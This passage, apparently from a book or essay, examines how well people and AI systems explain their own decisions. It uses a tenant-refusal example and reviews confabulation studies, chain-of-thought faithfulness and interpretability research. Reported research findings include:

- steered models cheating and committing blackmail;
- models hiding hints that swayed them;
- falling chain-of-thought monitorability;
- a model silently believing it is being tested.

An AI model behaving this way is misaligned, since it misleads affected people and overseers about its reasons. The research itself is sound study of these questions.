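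The results of another experiment fit better with the idea that the model has an emotion of its own. Berg and Kaiser gave one model a tool for clearing an unexplained "adjustment" to its workings. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns when the adjustment was strongly negative, 21% when it was half as strong, about 7% when it was random and 4–5% when it was positive. In one conversation, the model wrote that it had no personal experiences and cleared a negative adjustment in the same turn. People commonly treat similar behaviour in an animal as evidence of discomfort.

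None of this settles whether the model feels anything. A pattern could affect behaviour in every way that desperation does without the model feeling desperate. Both research teams leave that question open, and Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found *functional emotions*. A sentiment explanation of a machine's act can be true in this functional sense. Suppose a pattern for unease became active whenever the agent at the third branch read the applicant's street name, and subtracting that pattern turned refusals into acceptances. The unease would explain the refusals even if nobody had felt uneasy.

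### Writing an agent's story from its logs

For some machines, a program can automatically write the story of a decision. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) describes a system that does this for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Programmers write such an agent as an explicit set of beliefs, goals and plans. When the agent adopts a goal, it selects a plan that suits its current beliefs, forms an intention to carry out the plan, and acts.

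A logger attached to each agent records these events as they happen. A second component turns them into English sentences, which together form a narrative. If a user asks about one event, the system picks out the earlier events that caused it. Yan and colleagues propose three levels of detail:

- The *implementation level*, for the developers, describes events in the terms of the programming language, such as a message arriving or a plan failing.
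- The *design level*, for the designers, keeps only beliefs, goals and intentions. An action is explained by a new intention, and the intention by a new goal.
- The *domain level*, for users, would describe events in the terms of the work itself, such as lettings and rent.

They have built the first two levels and left the domain level for later, although it is the one that an applicant would need.

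Suppose a BDI agent had handled the applicant's form. Its log might show that it received the form, came to believe that the rent was 52% of her income, adopted the goal of deciding her application, selected the plan for incomes below the limit, and sent a refusal. This story avoids the main weakness of the stories about the officer, since nobody picked the events afterwards to suit the ending. The logged beliefs and plans are the ones the program used, and the rules of the programming language determine which event led to which. The log also records the order of events, so it would show if the agent refused on income before it looked at the address. That would settle a case that the counterfactual test could not.

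The scoring program leaves nothing comparable. Its developers could log every number it computes, but none is labelled as a belief about rent or a plan to refuse. Yan and colleagues can write rules that map low-level events to higher-level ones because a programmer has already divided the agent's reasoning into beliefs, goals and plans. Training does not produce such divisions, so someone would first have to discover what the numbers represent, and they may not correspond to beliefs, goals or plans. Yan and colleagues suggest extending their framework to learned systems and language-model agents. An agent that plans in words leaves readable sentences, but nothing guarantees that they caused the action in the way that a BDI agent's selected plan does.

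A learned program does have a history of another kind. Perhaps several tenants from the applicant's street defaulted, their records went into the training data, and the program came to give the postcode a low score. This resembles the arrears story about the officer, but the developers can test it by removing those tenants' records, retraining the program and seeing whether the applicant's score rises. The story explains how the program came to treat the postcode as it does, but it does not reveal any consideration on which the program acted, so it is a story about reasons why.

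### Does an ethical decision require temptation?

McDermott, who separated making ethical decisions from modelling ethical reasoning, also set a condition for a machine to know that it is making an ethical decision. In a passage that Wilks quotes in *A moral companion*, McDermott writes that "the machine must be tempted to do the wrong thing", and that some machines must give in. On this view, an ethical decision is a choice between courses of action that the machine considers and compares, so a cash machine never makes one, whether it hands over the money or keeps the card.

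McDermott also held that machines cannot make ethical decisions because they have no self-interest. Michael and Susan Anderson, who work on machine ethics, replied that this is an odd account of ethical dilemmas, which normally involve finding the best of several outcomes, whether or not the agent has a stake in them. Wilks agrees, pointing out that a Kantian theory would exclude self-interest from consideration, and that even on Hume's view a person's sentiments often conflict with their interests.

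These are good replies about self-interest, but they don't answer the point about temptation. The officer might be tempted to bend the 40% limit for an applicant she pities, even though she would gain nothing and might get into trouble.

Wilks finds the idea of temptation very attractive and connects it with a condition he once proposed for belief, that a machine has a belief only if it can compare two possible states of the world instead of simply acting on its data. But a machine can compare options without being tempted, as a chess program does when it compares millions of positions. To be tempted, a machine would have to represent an option as wrong and still be drawn to it.

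The scoring program does nothing like this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer in tests by Sofroniew and colleagues. When they subtracted "calm", the model asked in its written reasoning whether it was supposed to cheat, and then cheated. When it committed blackmail without any steering, it typically expressed some ethical concern. Subtracting "nervous" removed most of these reservations and made blackmail more common. So the model could describe an option as wrong while something pushed it towards that option, and it sometimes chose that option anyway. From outside, this roughly resembles temptation, though it does not show that the model wanted anything in the way a tempted person does.

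McDermott's condition still seems too strong. He requires each machine to feel temptation, though only some to give in to it. But an officer who had never felt any urge to go by postcode could know perfectly well that doing so was wrong. It is more plausible to treat temptation as evidence than as a requirement, because a machine that hesitates over an option it has called wrong is at least doing more than computing a score. And a machine that could never be tempted might still be part of an ethical decision. Whoever chose the scoring program at the second branch over a slower and more careful way of deciding may well have been tempted by its price.

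## How well do people know why they acted?

To find out why the letting officer refused the applicant, we could ask her. Her answer would be a *self-report*, an agent's account of why it acted. She might lie, or she might sincerely give an explanation she has no good grounds for, which is called a *confabulation*. Psychologists have tested how often sincere people get their own reasons wrong, and their results seem at first to conflict.

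### Choosing between identical stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

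In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, made students more likely to say "Tide" when the researchers asked them to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

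Nisbett and Wilson also drew on older experiments, including one from 1931 in which Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both at once, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint Maier had found to be no help. All of these people credited the twirled weight and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

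Bibb Latané and John Darley found something similar in a case with more moral weight. The more people overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure, the less likely any one of them is to help. Latané and Darley asked participants about this in every way they could think of, but the participants kept saying that the presence of others had not influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their own behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it. If someone says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, he may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. On this theory, people should identify the real cause of their behaviour when it is a plausible one, and a stranger should be able to identify it just as well.

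Nisbett tested both predictions with Nancy Bellows. Women read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file described her as attractive, listed superb academic credentials, or mentioned that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the readers expected to meet her. The readers rated the candidate and estimated how each factor had affected their ratings. Other people, who saw no file, guessed how such factors would affect their own judgement of a candidate.

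For ratings of intelligence, the readers' estimates of the factors' effects correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the candidate was, the readers' correlations were only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly.

If the letting officer answers in this way, she will say "income" because low income is a plausible reason to refuse a tenant. She may be right most of the time. But her answer would be no evidence of why she refused this tenant, because she would have given the same answer if she had refused because of the postcode.

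### Were the shoppers wrong about their reasons?

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to make mistakes. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

A more serious difficulty is that most of these studies compare groups. If learning a word pair raises the share of students who say "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of those who say it would have said it anyway. We cannot tell from the experiment which half, so a student who cites her mother's detergent may be right. Or the word pair may have worked only because her mother used Tide, in which case her answer is incomplete rather than false. Averages create a similar problem in the study of the job candidate. If the spilled coffee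 endeared her to half the readers and annoyed the other half equally, its average effect would be zero, and readers who correctly reported its influence would seem mistaken.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. A shopper might truthfully say that she felt each pair in turn and the last seemed the finest. She does not know why it seemed the finest, but working that out was not part of her decision. In the terms used earlier, quality was her motivating reason, while the pair's position was only an explanatory reason.

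This is a good defence of the shopper, but it helps the applicant less. Suppose the postcode made the officer see an ordinary income as worryingly low. She could then report accurately that the income had worried her, but her explanation would leave out the postcode's effect on how she saw it.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

In 1987 the psychologist Peter White judged Nisbett and Wilson's proposal "at present untestable", partly because a report can be accurate without coming from introspection. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) quoted this objection in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, but thought a better experiment could overcome it. They wanted cases in which a particular person's explanation could not explain what that person had done.

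In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the *other* photograph instead. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including everyone who later claimed to have noticed something, the researchers put the total at no more than 26%. They call this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

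The participants who missed a swap then explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some participants clearly confabulated, citing features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. But others cited features of the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman, so their explanations still included some of their real reasons.

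In the 2006 study, another 80 people noticed 27.5% of the swaps. Johansson and colleagues compared the wording of 163 explanations given after unnoticed swaps with 228 explanations of real choices, and found very few differences. We therefore cannot pick out the true explanations by how fluent, detailed or confident they are. The 2005 paper raises, without endorsing it, the possibility that people invent their reasons in ordinary cases too. The similar wording doesn't establish this, just as a mistaken witness sounding exactly like an accurate one doesn't establish that all witnesses are mistaken.

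The participants were also looking at misleading evidence while they answered. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment but left some photographs face down at first. Before participants turned these over, an interviewer helped them relive the moment of choosing by asking what they had seen, heard and felt, and steered them away from general justifications. Participants detected 80% of the swaps after these interviews. Without an interview, they detected about as few as participants in the original experiment.

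This shows that people can often recover more about a choice than they first report, but not that the reasons they recover are true, because someone who has spent several minutes remembering a face will probably notice if shown a different one. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found the opposite mistake, in which people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted because they had reached it through an incorrect action. People seem to judge what they chose partly from what they remember doing.

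An agency that wants to know why an officer refused an applicant should ask her before showing her the file. If she first sees a file marked "refused" that lists a low income, she may explain the refusal convincingly, even if she had accepted the applicant and a colleague had marked the wrong box.

### Arguing for the opposite moral view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, studied moral opinions, which people might be expected to hold more firmly than preferences about something as trivial as faces. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles. The others rated issues in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

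The researchers then asked each participant to read out three answers and explain them. When the participant turned the page, a slip of paper with some of the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. For instance, "forbidden" had become "permitted". The participant's ratings had not changed, so two of the three answers now expressed the opposite of their view.

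Participants corrected about 47% of the reversals, usually assuming they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Three raters who did not know the original answers then judged which side each participant had argued for. They agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

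Indifference alone does not explain why participants missed the reversals. Hall and colleagues excluded neutral answers, and the unnoticed reversals moved answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants noticed reversals more often when their views were stronger, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Those who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing than others.

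These results are weaker evidence about self-knowledge than the photographs. The participants were defending an opinion about surveillance, which isn't the same as claiming to know what led them to circle a number. Anyone who follows the news can probably think of decent arguments on both sides. The participants also had good evidence that they held the reversed view, because it was on paper beside their own mark and the experimenter repeated it to them. Hall and colleagues made it easy to correct an answer, with no time limit and no sign of disapproval, so politeness is unlikely to explain most of the failures, but trust in one's own mark might explain many of them.

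Hall and colleagues think the results support Haidt's view, familiar from moral dumbfounding, that people mostly construct their moral reasons afterwards. But they also see a problem for his view, because if a gut feeling had produced the original answer, the reversed statement should have felt wrong. They suggest that some of the new opinions might have lasted if nobody had explained the trick, so giving a reason may affect what a person thinks and does later, even if they didn't hold that reason before.

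### How much did each feature count?

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people do know their reasons. Across its five studies, 723 people in the United States made choices and another 421 were observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. In two studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they were real films, and choosers had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

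The method, which researchers have also applied to AI systems, compares two sets of *attribute weights*. An attribute weight is a number saying how much one feature of the options counted in a choice. The researchers estimate one set from the choices themselves. For example, if someone keeps picking the larger home despite its worse kitchen, size must have a high weight. In the standard model, the value of a home is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its weight:

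value = (weight 1 × attribute 1) + (weight 2 × attribute 2) + … + (weight 9 × attribute 9)

A computer program searches for the *fitted weights*, the weights that best explain all 100 choices. The chooser then says how much each attribute mattered, which gives the *reported weights*.

In an example with only three attributes, someone's fitted weights are 0.8 for size, 0.3 for the kitchen and 0.1 for quiet, and her reported weights are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. To calculate the correlation, we first subtract the average of each set, which is 0.4 in both cases, from its weights. This gives differences of 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3 for the fitted weights and 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 for the reported weights. Multiplying these differences in pairs and adding the results gives 0.08 − 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.16. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, √(0.26 × 0.14), or about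 0.19, to get a correlation of about 0.84.

She ranked the attributes correctly but underestimated how much she cares about size. When a choice is close, this error can lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose home A scores 0.9 for size, 0.2 for its kitchen and 0.5 for quiet, while home B scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Her fitted weights give A a value of 0.83 and B a value of 0.76, so she would probably choose A. Her reported weights give A 0.69 and B 0.84, so anyone relying on her account would expect her to choose B.

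People do not always weigh everything this way. Some consider a single attribute, some treat every attribute they care about as equally important, and some note only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted six models that covered these shortcuts and their possible combinations. Only 40% of choosers used the standard model, but earlier studies of this kind had assumed everyone did, so they probably underestimated how well people knew their own weights.

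| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who described their method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row matters because someone who chooses a home only by size can get a perfect correlation just by saying so. About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. Leaving out people who used a single attribute lowers the averages only slightly.

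People knew less about their method, meaning which shortcuts they had used. They described it fully correctly two or three times as often as the roughly 17% expected from guessing, but more than half still got some part of it wrong. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the researchers' other measures, including questionnaires about how well people thought they understood themselves, reliably predicted who would be accurate.

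### Could an observer have done as well?

People can correctly report why they acted without introspecting. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged studies in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists were partly right about how they weighed information, but argued that these people might only be repeating rules they had learned in training. They proposed a stricter test, in which people count as aware of an influence only if they report it more accurately than an observer given a general description of the situation.

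Morris and colleagues used a harder test. Each observer saw all of one chooser's choices and earned a bonus for accurately describing that person's weights and method. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers in the same studies. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to identify the correct method. They evidently knew something about how they decided that observers did not infer from their choices.

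Some of that extra knowledge may come from inference rather than introspection. A person might remember turning down a small flat years ago and infer that size matters to her. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background. These results make such inference a less likely explanation, although Morris and colleagues do not claim to have ruled it out.

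The researchers had also told the choosers at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices. Some may have settled on a rule, such as always taking the bigger home, and remembered it. That would still be knowledge of why they chose, much like Anscombe's practical knowledge. But the results may overstate how well people know why they chose when they decide without thinking about how they are doing it.

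Morris and colleagues described the experiment on homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a much lower correlation, 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher, and senior faculty members were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The experts were much better at predicting how many people would describe their own method correctly. Their average guess, 36%, was almost exactly right.

### Which questions people answer well

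The stocking and home studies test different kinds of knowledge. Morris and colleagues' models had a weight for each of a home's nine attributes but none for whether it appeared on the left or the right. If position had swayed someone's choices, the researchers would not have detected it. That person could still have reported all nine weights perfectly, and so done well on Morris's test while failing Nisbett and Wilson's.

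People are good at saying which features mattered to them when they had those features in front of them, made many similar choices and answered soon afterwards. They are less good at describing how they combined the features, and poor at detecting influences they would not have considered relevant, such as the order of the options, a casual hint or the number of bystanders. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to become less accurate and more stereotyped over time, because people forget what was present and assume the usual factors mattered.

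The strength of the preference may also matter. To reconcile choice blindness with the evidence for good introspection, *People confabulate with high confidence* proposes that people confabulate when "weak internal variables" support their decision. This seems plausible for a slight preference between two faces, and it would explain why people with stronger moral views noticed more reversals. It fits less well with the people who failed to notice that their most extreme answers had been changed.

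The officer could therefore probably say whether income or references had counted for more in the last hundred applications. We should trust her less about whether she would have read this applicant's payslip more generously if it had come from someone on a different street. The answer depends on what affected her view of the income, and she may have been aware only of thinking it was low.

### Motives people would rather not have

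People aren't ashamed of wanting a large kitchen, so their choice of home doesn't test how well they report self-serving or shameful motives. Those motives are often the ones that matter in an ethical explanation. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people making social choices may prefer not to know about their own biases, or may know about them but not want to admit them. An officer choosing between tenants has both temptations, particularly if she could lose her job for turning people away because of their address.

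Such a motive could go unreported even when the correlation is high. Suppose the officer's fitted weights are 0.8 for income, 0.5 for references, 0.3 for postcode and zero for six other items on the form. She reports the first two exactly but says the postcode had no effect. Across the nine items, her reported and fitted weights correlate at 0.94, which is better than the average for people choosing homes. By that measure she knows her own mind extremely well, yet she has left out the influence of the postcode, which is what the applicant most needs to know.

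## How accurately do AI systems report why they acted?

The language-model agent at the third branch could leave the postcode out of its explanation, as the officer did. Its plan for the applicant reads "Rent is 52% of income, so she may fall behind; refuse", and it will probably write something similar if she emails to ask why it turned her down. Researchers can test such explanations more strictly than people's because they can give the same model the same case again with one detail changed, and can train a model to have preferences they chose.

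### A stated reason is one more output

A language model writes one chunk of text at a time, running everything written so far through many layers of arithmetic to score each possible next chunk. It keeps no log of which numbers affected the choice. If the applicant asks why it refused her, it produces an answer the same way it produced the refusal, so the answer is a new output and not a record of the earlier calculation. The model has learned from many texts in which people explain such decisions, so it could write a plausible reason even if that reason had played no part in the refusal. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves in much the same way.

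A model could still report accurately why it acted, because within one conversation it can draw on the results of its earlier calculations as well as on the words. This is how hidden traces of earlier processing could affect the models' choices in Berg and Kaiser's experiments. But a model might not use those results when it explains itself.

The agent's plan differs from its email because the plan comes before the decision. Researchers call such text a *chain of thought*, and developers now train *reasoning models* to write long ones before they answer. A model calculates each word partly from the words before it, so a chain of thought can help cause the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or added mistakes to them. The effect on the model's answer varied a good deal from task to task.

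A model may also fail to report that its chain of thought affected its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a thought telling the model to leave out something people would expect it to mention, such as Einstein. One version gave the mild justification that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, while another expressed hatred of humans. As the title indicates, such thoughts changed what the models wrote, but the models did not report this influence.

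### Do models admit using a hint?

Researchers usually test a chain of thought by giving a model a hint and seeing whether it mentions the hint after using it, a method that resembles Maier's experiment with the two cords. Young writes that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models followed cues such as an expert's supposed opinion without mentioning them in their explanations.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is complete. When the researchers used rewards to train a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

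Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. Comparing each model's answers to the same question with and without a hint avoids a weakness of the study in which word pairs made students think of Tide. But even a trivial change of wording can alter a model's answer, so some of the models may have switched for other reasons, in which case there was no influence from the hint to report.

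Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought showed that the answer depended on the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
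| The automatic grading system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint was to list the wrong answer first. It changed the models' answers in only about 3% of cases, so they were less influenced by position than Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, at least on exam questions.

Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that appealed to authority or to their own consistency. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models may tend to comment on information that looks out of place. If so, the agent is more likely to mention a note saying "reject everyone from this street" than a postcode in its usual box on the form.

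Overall, models in Young's study acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that influenced them, but rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not reliably better. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8%, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted more statements as acknowledgements. Because the rates depend so much on the set-up, none of them measures how often models generally report what influenced them.

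The definition of an acknowledgement matters particularly for the professor hint. A second method, which normally counted any reference to the professor as an acknowledgement, gave a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The models evidently often mentioned the professor but presented the answer as their own conclusion. An officer might similarly write "applicant lives on Mill Street" in her notes but give income as her only reason.

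Young used a simple keyword search and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. "Suppress" seems too strong, because nobody had asked the models what influenced them, and people answering an exam question usually just explain why their answer is right. Still, the applicant would receive only the agent's email, which is less informative than its plan.

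### Reasoning that a model does not write down

A chain of thought is most revealing when the model needs it to reach the answer. If a model has to write down the steps of a calculation to get the right result, the text must contain some of what produced that result. A model that can do the same work internally may write down as much or as little of it as its training has encouraged.

The newest models can increasingly solve problems without putting their reasoning into words. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI found a related change in GPT-6 Astra. Its model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes "a substantial decrease" in how well observers can monitor the model through its chain of thought.

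An observer monitoring a model for cheating needs only some sign of it, which an incomplete chain of thought may contain. The applicant needs a full explanation, because any part left out could have decided her case.

### Can a model report its preferences when asked?

Hint tests show only what models mention unprompted, not what they could report if asked directly. Similarly, the officer may know that she uses postcodes even if she doesn't mention them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested what models can report when asked by comparing the attribute weights the models reported with the weights they actually used. Morris and colleagues had applied this method to people, and Plunkett's team improved on it by choosing the actual weights themselves.

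The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat, and Thor a refrigerator. The options differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. A negative weight for size meant that Macbeth preferred small flats. They then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples contained only the options and the character's choice, never the weights.

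To see what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character and calculated the weights that best explained those choices. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they asked each model to imagine making such a decision as the character and to say how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The model never saw its earlier choices, so it could not infer the weights from them.

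| Correlation between reported weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, which had not learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports by the models that had learned them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the researchers had not instilled, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
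| The same, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense can't explain the result in the second row. Nobody could guess that Macbeth likes low ceilings, and the original models, shown in the first row, did little or no better than chance. The correlation of 0.54 is moderate, though. Its square is about 0.29, so the reports accounted for roughly 29% of the variation in the weights GPT-4o was using.

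For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then repeated this with the halves swapped. The models were therefore reporting weights they had not been shown, and their accuracy rose to about 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues compare this with a correlation of about 0.80 for people choosing homes. The comparison is rough because those people had just made 100 choices between options with nine attributes, while the models had only five attributes to report but no memory of having chosen.

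The last two rows concern 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The models had learned nothing specific about these characters' tastes, so they relied on preferences they already had. Training in reporting had covered only instilled preferences, but it improved these reports too. This is the most promising result for the agent at the third branch, whose developers did not set its preferences using random numbers. It is less secure than the earlier results, though, because a model that chooses cereals for Valjean in a conventional way could use common sense about what a poor man would want to describe its weights fairly well. Training may have made it better at turning such a guess into numbers.

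### Is this introspection?

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting. When a model learned to choose as Macbeth would, it may also have learned to describe Macbeth as someone who likes low ceilings. It could then give an accurate description without drawing on whatever produces its choices. The researchers also say they have not tested whether the training would help with decisions of a quite different kind.

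How a model arrives at a correct report matters because, if separate processes produce the report and make the choice, one can change without the other. Suppose developers retrain the letting agent and it begins to penalise certain postcodes. A report that depended on the current decision process should change too, but a learned description might stay the same and become false. Researchers could investigate which kind of report a model gives by altering its preferences directly, without giving it new examples of choices, and checking whether its reports change to match.

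Anthropic reported in October 2025 that it had found signs that language models can introspect on their internal states. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* adapts methods from research on animals to test whether models can make strategic use of what they know about their own states. It avoids self-reports because a model might only be repeating how people talk about themselves. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong evidence of assessing their own confidence and acting on it. This is a form of self-knowledge, but knowing how confident one is in a decision is different from knowing what produced it.

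### Newer models compared with people

*Worth the Weight* describes two studies in which 436 people and several language models chose between homes that differed on six attributes, then reported in two formats how much weight they had given each attribute. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs. The more advanced models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people.

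The preprint concludes that the ability is relatively new. Even the three better models are old by the standards of late 2026, so models now in use may well be more accurate. However, these models were using their ordinary preferences. Most people want a home that is bigger, quieter and cheaper, and a model with similar preferences could score well just by reporting what most people want. Morris and colleagues used observers to guard against this in people. Plunkett and colleagues' random weights are a better safeguard, because they separate knowledge of one's own preferences from knowledge of everyone else's.

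### Does a model explain itself better than another model could?

If a model has special access to its own workings, it should explain them better than an equally capable outsider. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* with questions about what happens inside a model. They found the answers using established methods of analysis, then trained several models to predict them.

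There were three types of question:

- What does a particular pattern of internal activity represent? If "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" all activate it, a good answer would be "city names".
- What happens if we replace some internal activity with activity from a different input? For example, would the model still complete "Paris is the capital of" in the same way if we substituted activity from a sentence about Rome?
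- What happens if we remove part of the input? If a question contains "Hint: B", would the model have given a different answer without it?

The last type is the counterfactual question the applicant wants answered, such as whether the agent would still have refused her if the form had not included her postcode.

Li and colleagues found that models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them on all three types. Their most detailed results concern patterns of activity in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Without training, it described its own patterns poorly, and an automatic judge gave the best of five attempts an average score of 40 out of 100. After training on other patterns, it scored 76. Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from a different family, scored 70 on Llama-3.1-8B's patterns with the same training. Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine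 times as large as Llama-3.1-8B, scored 64.

The gap widened when the models had to describe complete internal states instead of single patterns. Here the score was 100 times the correlation between the activity a description implied and the actual activity. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 50, Qwen3-8B scored 21, and the larger Llama model scored 13.

These results show that intelligence is not enough to explain another model, but they do not show that each model has access that no other model could share. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the target, did as well as the target itself on both tests (77 and 49). When Li and colleagues first matched the larger Llama's internal activity to the target's, its scores rose from 64 to 74 and from 13 to 34. Having internal states organised in a similar way seems to help, and a model naturally has this in common with itself. Even the "self-explaining" model,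 though, was a retrained copy that described the unchanged original.

The phrase "privileged access" makes this sound more like human introspection than it is. It could still be useful to the letting agency, which could train a copy of its agent to answer questions about the original, then check a sample of the answers by experiment.

### Translating internal activity into text

Other methods try to read the model's internal activity directly instead of relying on its own account. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a snapshot of the model's activity, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training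 rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to contain information about the numbers.

This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, but they read as plausible interpretations and became more informative as training went on. They could reveal, for example, that a model had inferred a user's gender or occupation from the context. A description like this might alert the agency that its agent had guessed an applicant's ethnicity from her name and street. It would not show that the guess affected the decision, just as the fact that the officer read the postcode does not show that she acted on it.

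Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not said so. The researchers supported their findings with independent methods. Such a belief matters to an ethical explanation, since a model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested is no more trustworthy than the rescuer who wanted praise.

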